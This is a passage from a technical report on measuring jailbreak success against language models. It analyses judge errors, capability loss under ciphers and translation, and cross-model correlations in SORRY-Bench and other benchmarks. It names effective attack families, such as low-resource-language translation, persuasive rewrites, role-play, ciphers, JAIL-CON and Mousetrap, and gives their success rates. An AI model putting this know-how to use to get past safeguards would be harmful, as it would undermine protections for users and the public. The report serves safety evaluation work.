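These errors are large enough to change rankings. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge, which reverses the order of the two models. The choice of judge can also change the ranking of attacks. Souly and colleagues paid people to label 1,361 responses to 17 attacks, and compared the resulting ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the rankings from automated judges. The StrongREJECT judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one. For keyword matching the correlation was −0.39, so attacks that it ranked higher tended to be ranked lower by people.

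### How much a transform damages the answer

Souly and colleagues suspected that many attacks got past a model's refusals but left it unable to give a good answer. When they tried to reproduce Yong and colleagues' finding that requests in Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4, the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. A poor response to a harmful request could come from reluctance or inability, so they ran two experiments in which reluctance should play no part.

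Souly and colleagues tested 37 attacks in two experiments. In one, they applied the attacks to 313 harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. In the other, they applied the attacks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models also tended to produce the worst answers. They concluded that attacks that bypass safety training generally reduce a model's abilities.

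The experiments identified refusals by keyword matching, so an attack that confused a model into an irrelevant response would count as reducing refusals and would also lower the quality of the model's answers. Failure to understand the prompt could therefore explain some of the relationship between fewer refusals and worse answers, and the experiments don't show that getting past a refusal itself makes a model less capable.

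The damage has since become much smaller, at least for Claude models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 attacks, 19 of which used ciphers, to harmless questions from five biology and science benchmarks. They tested five models and ran the strongest, Opus 4.6, both normally and with its longest reasoning setting. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result. The loss is the percentage of the model's normal accuracy that disappears under attack:

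loss = 1 − accuracy under attack / normal accuracy

The table averages their published accuracies over the five benchmarks. The last column is the average of the five losses.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
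| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, longest reasoning | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

Even the 7.7% loss comes mostly from a single benchmark on planning DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four benchmarks, Opus 4.6 with the longest reasoning lost an average of about three percentage points.

Most of the improvement on encodings seems to come from models getting better at decoding them. Leetspeak, base64 and Morse code barely reduced the stronger models' performance, while a few elaborate ciphers remained difficult for all of them. When Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three models on one benchmark, they found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and accuracy, and Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Misreading is therefore an unlikely explanation when Opus 4.5 gives a harmless response to a request in base64,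 but a likely one when Haiku 4.5 does so for a request in an elaborate cipher.

When a study includes both weak and strong models, these differences in reading ability would make scores on different ciphers correlate, as they did for Models C and D. They could also weaken the correlation between cipher scores and scores on plain rewording, which nearly every model can read. Among strong models, score differences on common encodings should depend more on refusals.

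The study probably underestimates comprehension failures because its multiple-choice answer options appeared in plain text even when a cipher hid the question. A model could sometimes pick the right option without decoding anything. All the models came from Anthropic, which also ran the study, and none of the 28 attacks was an ordinary translation or a plain rewording.

Reading a cipher is also easier than working in one. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave long research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training and told it to keep its instructions and reasoning in cipher. ROT13 reduced its scores by only 1.7%, but Morse code reduced them by 60.7%. The model often slipped back into plain text, so the reductions could be different if it used the cipher throughout.

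Paraphrasing a prompt can also make a model's answers worse. According to Zhu and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku on harmless problems and found that performance fell by over 90% in some cases when an attack used another model to rephrase the question. That is a far larger drop than base64 causes in a strong model today. The rewriting model can leave out a number or change the question, and the answer will then be wrong however well the tested model understands English. A low score on paraphrased attacks might therefore mean that the paraphrases no longer asked for anything harmful.

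### Separating inability from refusal

Asking harmless questions in the same form is the most direct control. If the model doesn't refuse them, the share it answers well combines its chance of understanding the transform with its chance of producing an answer. Dividing the attack success rate by this share estimates how often the model fails to refuse a harmful request that it understands:

failure to refuse = attack success rate / success rate on harmless requests

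Models A and B from the earlier example both failed to refuse half of the requests they understood, but A read base64 badly and B read it well, so their attack success rates in base64 were 4% and 36%. On harmless questions in base64, A would succeed 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of the time and B 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Dividing each model's attack success rate by its success rate on harmless questions gives 50% for both, which is the rate at which they fail to refuse requests they understand.

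The estimate becomes unreliable when a model can hardly read the transformed prompts. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, A's 50% in base64 has a standard error of about 30 percentage points, compared with about 7 in Swahili, which A reads well. For a model like A, testers should report that base64 is not a usable test rather than report a low success rate.

The harmless questions also need to be about as long and difficult as the harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues found an average accuracy loss of 21.8% on their most reasoning-heavy benchmark and 12.0% on one that mainly tests recall. Attacks that added more text to the prompt also tended to reduce accuracy more. Testing with easy trivia questions would therefore overstate how well a model could answer a complicated harmful request in the same cipher.

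Some models also refuse harmless questions written in a suspicious form, so this control can't distinguish a failure to read the prompt from a refusal to answer it. Testing a model without safety training, as Souly and colleagues did with Dolphin, avoids this problem, but Dolphin may read ciphers or Zulu better or worse than the model the tester cares about. A developer can instead use a version of the same model without refusal training, but outside testers of closed models usually have no access to one.

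A decode-and-repeat check asks the model to write the transformed text out in plain English, and the tester compares the result with the original. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking, and the one that had the model decode the text before answering was most often the best for Opus 4.5 and for Opus 4.6 with the longest reasoning. The check belongs in a separate conversation from the attack, because decoding first can improve the answer, and putting the request into plain text could make the harm easier to recognize. A model may also refuse to repeat a harmful request that it has understood, so harmless text of the same length makes a cleaner test.

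A model can pass the decoding check and still be unable to answer. When Vicuna responded by translating the request, it would have passed if the translation was accurate, even though it had not understood that it should answer. Zhu and colleagues also cite a finding by Guo and colleagues that models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled to reason in it. The decoding check can show where a failure begins, but the harmless questions test everything an attack needs the model to do.

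Neither control corrects the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack (here, each transform). People have to label some of the responses the judge marked as failures, as well as some it marked as successes, to find out how many real successes it missed. For translated prompts, they should ideally read each response in the language the model wrote it in, since machine translation into English may introduce or conceal errors. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a valid comparison of English and French needs one definition of harm but may need different procedures for detecting it.

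Measuring a judge's error rate takes many human labels. If the judge misclassifies about 10% of failed responses, estimating that rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence requires labelling about 140 of them. Repeating this for every combination of eight models and three transforms requires nearly 3,400 labels. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have people label 1,361 responses, so at their prices the labelling would cost about $6,000, plus any extra for people who read Zulu or Guarani.

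## Correlations across models in published results

Few studies publish the success rates needed to check whether models that do badly under one transform also do badly under the others. SORRY-Bench publishes them all, so anyone can calculate the correlations, though its models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones.

### Eight models under twenty transforms

Xie and colleagues wrote their 440 seed requests as instructions, ten on each of 44 topics. Their 20 transforms are six changes of style (such as slang, misspellings and technical terms), five kinds of persuasion, four encodings and five languages. They tested 56 models on the plain requests but, because of computing costs, tested only some of them on the transforms. The published table covers eight models.

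Each model gave one response per prompt. The judge, a small model fine-tuned on human labels, counted a response as compliance if it contained substantial content that helped with the request. It counted nonsense and mere repetition of the request as refusals, so comprehension failures were also scored as refusals. The study had no control to separate comprehension failures from actual refusals.

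The published table lists each model's baseline rate and the change from baseline under each transform, so adding the two gives the absolute rate. For example, GPT-4o complied with 30% of the plain requests and its change under Malayalam was −4 points, so its Malayalam rate is 26%. Here are the absolute rates for seven of the transforms, where ASCII means writing each character as its numeric code.

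| Model | Baseline | Technical terms | Logical appeal | ASCII | Caesar | French | Malayalam | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 49% | 90% | 42% | 46% | 32% | 26% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 31% | 68% | 1% | 2% | 21% | 37% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 32% | 60% | 2% | 1% | 27% | 60% | 55% |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 45% | 78% | 3% | 2% | 43% | 61% | 69% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 35% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 26% | 73% | 74% |
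| Vicuna-7B | 35% | 48% | 73% | 1% | 3% | 42% | 8% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 83% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 76% | 79% | 0% | 1% | 67% | 15% | 27% |

Xie and colleagues rounded both the baseline and the change to the nearest point, so a converted rate can be off by up to a point. Chance variation is also small. With 440 requests, a rate varies by about two points by chance, while the baseline rates have a standard deviation of about 20 points across models, so their reliability is about 0.99. The panel's main weakness is that it has only eight models.

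### One correlation in full

Xie and colleagues did not publish correlations, so the ones below were calculated for this report from their rates. For example, the correlation between the baseline and Malayalam starts from their average rates, 36.4% and 36.1%. The next table gives each model's difference from each average, in percentage points, and the product of the two differences.

| Model | Baseline minus average | Malayalam minus average | Product |
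|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −6.4 | −10.1 | 65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −20.4 | 0.9 | −18 |
| Llama-3-8B | −14.4 | 23.9 | −343 |
| Llama-3-70B | −1.4 | 24.9 | −34 |
| Gemma-7B | −18.4 | 36.9 | −678 |
| Vicuna-7B | −1.4 | −28.1 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.6 | −27.1 | −831 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 31.6 | −21.1 | −668 |

The products add up to −2,468. The squared distances add up to 2,942 for the baseline and 4,625 for Malayalam. The Pearson correlation is the sum of products divided by the square root of the product of the other two sums:

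r = −2,468 / √(2,942 × 4,625) = −0.67

Models that comply more with plain English requests tend to comply less in Malayalam, at least in this panel. To get a 95% confidence interval for the correlation r, Fisher's method converts it to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which is −0.81 here. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.45 for eight models. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to r gives an interval from −0.93 to 0.07, which includes zero, so even a correlation this large is compatible with no correlation.

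A rank correlation applies the Pearson formula to the models' ranks, so one extreme rate can't dominate the result. The rank correlation between the baseline and Malayalam rates is −0.60, close to the Pearson value.

### Which transforms follow the baseline

| Pair | Pearson r | 95% interval | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and French | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Baseline and question form | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.96 |
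| Baseline and technical terms | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Baseline and misspellings | 0.97 | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Baseline and logical appeal | 0.26 | −0.54 to 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Baseline and ASCII | −0.15 | −0.77 to 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Baseline and Malayalam | −0.67 | −0.93 to 0.07 | −0.60 |
| Malayalam and Tamil | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Malayalam and French | −0.64 | −0.93 to 0.12 | −0.55 |

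The correlations in the first four rows are about as clear as a sample of eight models allows. Turning an instruction into a question, adding technical terms, misspelling words or translating into French leaves the models in nearly the same order as before. These transforms can still change compliance rates. Adding technical terms raised compliance in all eight models by similar amounts, 8 to 19 points, so a tester who wanted only a ranking could have skipped that transform.

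Without Mistral and OpenChat, the correlation with the baseline is still 0.97 for French and 0.90 for technical terms. These two models have baseline rates about twice as high as any other model's, so they could have produced a high correlation by themselves.

French and technical terms also correlate with each other, at 0.97, but both follow the baseline so closely that a high correlation is expected. Their partial correlation, which estimates how far the two rates still vary together once the baseline is held fixed, is about 0.14, though rounding in the published rates could change that figure considerably. The high correlation is therefore little evidence that translation and paraphrase expose a shared weakness specific to altered requests. It mostly reflects that a model which answers a request in plain English also answers it in French.

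A high baseline on SORRY-Bench also does not always mean that a safeguard failed. The 44 topics include legal advice, which most of the 56 models gave freely, and advice on adult topics, which OpenAI's published guidelines came to permit. The correlations between the baseline, French and technical-terms results therefore partly reflect each developer's view of what a model should answer. A benchmark restricted to requests that every developer forbids might give lower correlations and would be a better test of a shared vulnerability.

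Logical appeal, one of the persuasive rewritings, changed the order of the models more. Gemma, the second strictest model under plain requests, went from 18% to 85% compliance, passing Mistral, the second most permissive, which went from 67% to 80%. This fits the earlier distinction between plain rewording, which mostly preserves the models' order, and persuasive rewriting, which adds an argument. But the interval for the correlation is wide, from −0.54 to 0.82, and the models have less room to differ when their rates all fall between 60% and 90%.

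### Two kinds of translation

French correlates with the baseline at 0.99 and with Malayalam at −0.64, so a benchmark that averaged French and Malayalam into one "translation" score would combine two negatively correlated rankings. Malayalam and Tamil put the eight models in exactly the same order. Like French, Chinese correlates strongly with the baseline (0.96), while Marathi falls in between, at −0.21 with the baseline and 0.82 with Malayalam.

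The most likely reason is that some models read Malayalam poorly. Xie and colleagues found that Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat struggled with Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, and their annotators saw some models just repeat a translated request. Two of those three models are the most compliant in English, so their low compliance rates in Malayalam lower the correlation, although nobody knows whether they would refuse a Malayalam request they understood.

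Leaving out the three models changes the correlation between baseline and Malayalam from −0.67 to −0.13. With only five models left, the interval runs from −0.91 to 0.85, which is too wide to show how the two are related among models that read both languages. The negative correlation is therefore poor evidence that models that are stricter in English are weaker in Malayalam. The correlation between Malayalam and Tamil remains high without the three models, at 0.97.

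Those five still differ in how much their rates change with language. GPT-4o's rates in all five languages are within four points of its English rate. Gemma's rise by 55 to 60 points in the three low-resource languages but by only 8 in French. Gemma must understand a request to help with it, so its Malayalam score does reflect failures to refuse. A tester who had checked only French would have missed the scale of these failures and ranked Gemma among the safest models in the panel.

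### How one model makes the encodings agree

ASCII and Caesar correlate at 0.998, the highest value in the data. Taken at face value, this would be very strong evidence of a general weakness to encoding.

The correlation between ASCII and the Caesar cipher comes almost entirely from GPT-4o, which complied with 42% of requests in ASCII and 46% in the cipher. The other seven models complied with no more than 3% in either encoding. On a scatter plot, seven points would be near the origin and one far away, so a straight line would fit them well. The table shows how three correlations change when GPT-4o is left out.

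| Pair | All eight models | Without GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII and Caesar | 0.998 | 0.52 |
| ASCII and Morse code | 0.87 | −0.08 |
| ASCII and logical appeal | 0.54 | −0.48 |

The right-hand column is no more reliable than the left. Without GPT-4o, the ASCII rates range from 0% to 3%, a spread of about 13 requests out of 440, and rounding alone could account for much of it. The comparison does show that the panel has one usable observation about encoding. The rank correlation between ASCII and Caesar across all eight models is 0.77, but that too mostly reflects the order of rates near zero.

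GPT-4o's own scores also vary between encodings. It complied with 10% of requests in Morse code and none in Atbash. Xie and colleagues attribute most models' low encoding scores to a failure to understand the prompts. The same explanation would fit GPT-4o's score on Atbash, a cipher that the older GPT-4 handled much worse than Caesar in tests by Yuan and colleagues. If so, the encoding scores in this panel measure which ciphers a model could read in 2024. Testing whether weakness to encoding goes with weakness to translation requires models that can decode the text, and this panel has only one.

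### Why changes from baseline should not be correlated

The published table lists changes from baseline, and correlating these changes gives badly wrong answers. For ASCII and Malayalam, the changes correlate at +0.68, while the absolute rates correlate at −0.13.

Both columns of changes have the same baseline subtracted from them. Let A and M be a model's rates under two transforms and B its baseline rate. The covariance of the changes, which is the top half of the correlation before scaling, is

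cov(A − B, M − B) = cov(A, M) − cov(A, B) − cov(M, B) + var(B)

The last term is the variance of the baseline, which is always positive and has nothing to do with either transform. In the SORRY-Bench data, using the same sums of products as in the worked example, the four terms are

−330 + 322 + 2,468 + 2,942 = 5,402

Only the −330 describes how ASCII and Malayalam vary together. The positive total comes from the baseline.

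If A, M and B are unrelated and equally variable, the first three terms are zero and the covariance equals the variance of B. Each change has twice that variance, so the changes correlate at 0.5 even though the rates don't correlate.

Atbash is the most extreme case. All eight models scored 0% or 1% on it, so its absolute rates don't show how the models differ. Its changes from baseline still range from −16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −68 for OpenChat, but only because OpenChat started from a higher baseline. Logical appeal raises rates instead, and models with low baselines have the most room to rise. The two sets of changes correlate at 0.89, which a reader could easily mistake for a strong link between encoding and persuasion.

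Subtracting the baseline is fine for describing how much one transform changes one model's behaviour, but absolute rates are safer for comparing transforms across models. A partial correlation can remove the baseline's influence without adding a shared term. The partial correlation between Malayalam and Tamil is 0.99, so the baseline does not explain their agreement.

### A model with no room for disagreement

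A much larger set of models appears in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, a public collection of AI test results broken down by individual question. It includes a statistical fit to the human labels that Xie and colleagues collected, covering 7,200 responses from 31 models to 450 requests under 19 conditions. (The 450 probably reflects an earlier version of the benchmark. Xie, Qi and colleagues' *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025) records that they later dropped a category, "Impersonation", as ambiguously defined.)

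The fit is a Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams. It predicts the chance that a response gets one label rather than the other:

p = σ(θ − z + c)

Here each model has a single number θ, each request has a number z, and each condition, such as slang or a cipher, has a number c. The function σ turns their sum into a probability. The lab fitted these numbers to 80% of the responses and tested them on the rest.

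On the held-out responses the fit had an AUC of 0.883, which is the chance that it ranks two responses with different labels in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. One number per AI model, plus adjustments for the request and the condition, therefore predicts the labels well. This suggests, but does not establish, that a single vulnerability lies behind all the transforms.

The formula can't support that conclusion, because it assumes it. Compare two models on the same request under the same condition. The difference between the two sums is

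(θ₁ − z + c) − (θ₂ − z + c) = θ₁ − θ₂

When two AI models are compared under the same condition, the effect of the condition cancels out. Whatever the data look like, the fitted statistical model must therefore put the two in the same order under French, Malayalam and ASCII, with the same gap between them in log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)). It cannot represent an interaction, such as one AI model being weak only to ciphers and another only to translation.

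Going from English to Malayalam lowered Mistral's log-odds of complying by about 3.0 and raised Gemma's by about 2.5. A single condition effect hides this difference because it has to shift both models by the same amount, about −0.26 if the two changes are averaged. Ignoring differences between requests, that shift would predict Malayalam compliance rates of 61% for Mistral and 15% for Gemma. The actual rates were 9% and 73%.

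A fit can make errors like these and still have a high AUC. Some requests get a refusal from almost every model and some models refuse almost everything, so θ and z alone can predict many of the labels. Eight of the 31 models had the same label on every response in the sample, which makes their labels easy to predict but gives their θ no finite value. About half of Xie and colleagues' labels are for untransformed requests, so predicting them doesn't require estimating the effect of a transform.

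The direct test would be to add a separate parameter for each pair of model and transform, then check whether predictions on held-out responses improve. Half of the 7,200 labels, spread over 31 models and about 18 transforms, gives only six or seven labels per pair, which is little data for this test. Grouping the transforms into families would give more labels per pair.

Other studies allow more than one underlying factor. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted statistical models of this general kind to results from eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, and found three factors, including refusal strictness and truthfulness. They explain in a forum post of the same title that they ran the evaluations themselves to get a complete set of responses. A broad tendency to refuse therefore seems to be real and measurable. But a factor found across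 benchmarks need not predict how a model responds to every transform of the same request, and a model that is strict overall could still comply with a harmful request in Malayalam.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest analysis of how the success of different attacks correlates across models. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, they applied 11 attacks to 65 models and found that three principal components explained 89% of the variation in attack success. They take this as a sign that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

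These were mainly tests of unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B to forget hazardous biology using eight unlearning methods and saved eight checkpoints for each. Another team's model, trained with one of the same methods, brought the total to 65. Success meant higher accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, so the attacks were meant to restore lost knowledge.

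Only five of the 11 attacks changed the input alone. GCG and AutoPrompt use the model's gradients to search for disruptive text to add. BEAST searches for such text without gradients, and a modified version of PAIR has another model write it. The fifth is a hand-written prefix. The other six changed the model itself. Two altered its internal activations, one removed 15% of its weights, one fine-tuned it on harmless text and two fine-tuned it on biology papers.

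Success under the five input attacks correlated at between 0.78 and 0.97. That is much closer agreement than SORRY-Bench shows between families, but the five attacks are similar. Each adds one fixed piece of text meant to work on any question, and none paraphrases, encodes or translates the question itself. PAIR normally rewrites the whole prompt, but the researchers changed it so that it no longer did. They also tried translation, but left it out because it consistently failed in their setting. The results therefore show that success correlates across similar attacks, but they are not evidence about how paraphrase, encoding and translation relate.

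A cluster analysis, which joins the attacks whose results are most alike, mostly grouped them by how they work. However, removing weights and fine-tuning on harmless text gave results similar to those of the input attacks that don't use gradients, although these methods have little in common on the surface. The two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers differed from all the other attacks and from each other.

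The 89% also depends on the scale of the scores, which the researchers centred but did not rescale. Attacks whose success varied most therefore had the most influence on the components, and these were probably the fine-tuning attacks. In the best checkpoint for each unlearning method, the most effective input attack raised accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points and the most effective tampering attack by 8 to 47. Three components could cover most of the variation in fine-tuning and still miss differences among the input attacks.

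The shared baseline that distorted the SORRY-Bench changes also affects these correlations, because every score is an increase over the same model's accuracy before the attack. A checkpoint that has forgotten little has little to regain under any attack, which lowers all of its scores. In the component analysis, the researchers gave more weight to models that had unlearned well, which should reduce the problem but not remove it.

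Che and colleagues acknowledge that the 65 models are not independent observations either. All of them come from one original model, and most training runs supplied eight checkpoints each. The number of unlearning methods is therefore probably a better guide to the sample size than the number of checkpoints.

The researchers repeated the analysis on refusals, which are closer to this report's question. They used the StrongREJECT judge to score responses from nine versions of Llama-3-8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with anything. Three components explained 96% of the variation, and every attack had a positive weight on the first, as we would expect if some models were more vulnerable in general. But nine models can produce at most eight components, and the model trained to comply is likely to be an outlier, as GPT-4o was for ciphers. The researchers found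 no reliable correlation between input attacks and tampering in the same nine models.

Their most useful finding for a tester may be that a model's scores on four other attacks help predict how it will do under the worst input attack. The predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.77 when all four were input attacks, and at 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks. The best combinations usually included several types of attack. If all the attacks had measured the same thing, mixing types would have helped only by averaging out noise.

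### Thirty attacks on ten models

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn published attack papers into working code, then ran 30 attacks against ten models with one set of requests and one judge. Under the original papers' conditions, the reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, though the differences for individual attacks ranged from −16 to +20 points.

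The average attack success rate was 78.8% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29.5% against GPT-5.1 and 9.1% against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Every attack succeeded at least 50% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, while only five reached 20% against GPT-OSS-120B, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was the weaker of the two under at least 25 of the 30 attacks. A general vulnerability would produce this pattern, and because the attacks are so varied, this is stronger evidence for one than anything in SORRY-Bench. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo is much older than GPT-OSS-120B, and almost every kind of safety work improved between their releases.

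Attack success rates vary widely within a single model. Six attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.1, while another succeeded 94% of the time. Half of the attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, but Mousetrap, which hides the request behind several steps of disguise, succeeded 82% of the time. Fang and colleagues conclude that a model has a profile of vulnerabilities, and that no single robustness score holds for every attack.

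The paper sorts the attacks into five families by how each one packages the request. Eleven use obfuscation, which includes ciphers, word puzzles and masked words. Eleven wrap the request in a story or role, three put it in a formal structure such as code, three reword it, and two mix strategies. The rewording attacks were the least effective, at 39.3% on average, and the formal ones were the most effective, at 66.0%. There is no translation family, so the matrix can't show whether the success of encoding attacks correlates with that of translation attacks.

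Models reacted differently to the same attack families. GPT-5.1 complied 65.2% of the time under formal attacks and 26.0% under obfuscation. The order was reversed for GPT-OSS-120B, which averaged 2.1% under formal attacks and at least 7.5% under obfuscation. However, that reversal depends on Mousetrap, one of the 11 obfuscation attacks, which succeeded 82% of the time. GPT-5.1's obfuscation average also depends heavily on two attacks, both variants of JAIL-CON, which succeeded 94% and 90% of the time. Without them, the average falls from 26% to about 11%. The 94% variant never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B.

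Whether GPT-5.1 or GPT-4 appears more vulnerable depends on how the attacks search for a working prompt. Five attacks draw many random variants and keep any that works. Their average success rate was slightly higher on GPT-5.1 (50.9%) than on GPT-4 (45.0%). Six attacks revise the prompt in response to the model's refusals, and their average was much lower on GPT-5.1 (26.8%) than on GPT-4 (71.5%). But the first group includes two JAIL-CON variants, and without them its average on GPT-5.1 would be about 24%. The reversal could therefore be due to JAIL-CON rather than to random search.

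Fang and colleagues ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, including the number of attempts, so differences between families also reflect differences in effort. This matters less when comparing two models under the same attack, where the gaps are often too large for chance or effort to explain. JAIL-CON succeeded 94% of the time against one model and 0% against another, which shows that the models have different weaknesses. An average over all 30 attacks would hide this difference.

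## How the families compare on recent models

Most benchmarks published in 2026 report each attack family's average success rate, but few report its success rate on each model. Averages don't show whether two families rank models in the same order. Two families can have the same average even if each breaks a different half of the models.

### Attack categories in the MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues tested eight models that anyone can download, three small and five larger, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 among the larger ones. For each of 11 kinds of harm, they chose 24 seed requests that most of their 12 screening models answered safely but at least two answered unsafely. They left one of their 12 attacks out of the analysis because of a problem with the judge.

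Role-play and template attacks got unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and two categories of small changes to the text did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. The baseline rate was 11.08%, so these simpler attacks added less than four percentage points on average. The paper reports no separate rate for translation.

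Encoding and small text changes have similar average rates, but possibly for different reasons. Maple and colleagues suggest that the rate for encoding may be low because models fail to understand the encoded prompts, but nearly any model can read a misspelled request.

The effect of the attacks also differed greatly between models. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by an average of about 21 points in the three small models and 7.57 points across all eight. If every model counts equally, the average change in the five larger models must have been close to zero.

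Three of those five (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations:

- The models may really be robust.
- They may have failed to decode or follow the transformed prompts.
- They may have recognized the format of an attack and refused it whatever it asked for.
- The judge may have failed to read disguised responses.
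- The way the models sample their responses may have affected the result.

A small drop could also be due to chance, since a baseline rate near 11% has a standard error of about two percentage points with 264 requests. Testing harmless questions in the same formats would help separate these explanations.

### An impossible success rate

The judge in this benchmark makes many errors. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Putting these error rates into the correction formula for judge errors gives a true rate under attack of

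a = (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) ≈ −0.42

Even role-play, the most successful category, comes out with a success rate of about −0.05, which is impossible. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of safe responses throughout the benchmark, it would have reported at least that share of responses as unsafe even for a model that never complied.

The error rates from the labelled set therefore can't hold across the whole benchmark. As long as the judge flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, it can't have wrongly flagged more than 18.65% of the safe responses to attacks, which is less than half the rate measured on the labelled set. One possible reason for the difference is that the labelled set contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. It had 859 responses to only 15 seed requests, and it left out two attacks that the researchers added later. One person labelled all but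 40 of the responses.

The judge's false alarms may be more common for some families than others, which could distort the comparison. Suppose role-play and encoding each really succeed 10% of the time, and the judge detects 83.6% of real successes in each. The measured success rate would be 35.7% for role-play if the judge wrongly flagged about 30% of the safe responses, and 13% for encoding if it wrongly flagged about 5%. Both error rates are below the measured 37.9%, so judge errors could account for the whole difference. Nobody has shown that they do, and role-play often does well in other studies, but the published error rates don't rule it out.

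False alarms could also explain why different kinds of harm have such similar rates under attack. Baseline rates ranged from 1.56% for violent crime to 20.31% for sexual content, but under attack the rates for all kinds of harm were between 14.78% and 22.66%. Maple and colleagues point out that attacks have the most refusals to overcome among the requests that models refuse most often. But if the judge wrongly flagged about 15% of safe responses to attack prompts on any subject, no kind of harm could score much below 15%, however well the models refused.

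They have withheld each model's results by attack category, partly because they can't yet give reliable margins of error. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a model that does badly under encoding also does badly under role-play.

### Three Claude models under four kinds of attack

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports results by model and attack, but only for three Anthropic models. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

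The TAP and PAIR attacks use another model to write a prompt, read the target's response and try again. TAP explores several versions at once and drops the weak ones. PAP rewrites the prompt once to make it persuasive. H4RM3L applies six fixed transforms, which include base64 and ciphers but also role-play and an encyclopedia format.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (search over many rewrites) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
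| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 7.66%, incomplete | 4.70%, incomplete | Not run |
| PAP (one persuasive rewrite) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L (fixed transforms) | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The fixed transforms almost never worked. Their success rates are shares of attempts, with six attempts per request, so the share of requests broken could be higher. But even if every success broke a different request, the six transforms together would have broken only about 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. Zhu and colleagues found that the older Opus 4.6 could read base64 with little loss of accuracy, so Opus 4.8 probably understood the base64 requests and refused them. It may not have understood the more elaborate ciphers, and Franco doesn't report results for each transform separately.

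PAIR and TAP had far more chances to succeed than a fixed transform. One PAIR attempt could involve 12 rounds in each of eight parallel searches, or up to 96 prompts. PAP is a fairer comparison because, like a fixed transform, it sends one prompt per attempt. On Opus 4.8, PAP succeeded about 18 times as often as the fixed transforms.

Fable 5 was the safest of the three models and Fable 5.1 the least safe under both TAP and PAP. However, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 under TAP is only 0.23 points, well within chance, so the two attacks may not agree on the order of those models. The difference in log-odds between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is about 0.6 under TAP and 3.0 under PAP. A Rasch model, which gives each AI model one vulnerability score, requires those two differences to be equal.

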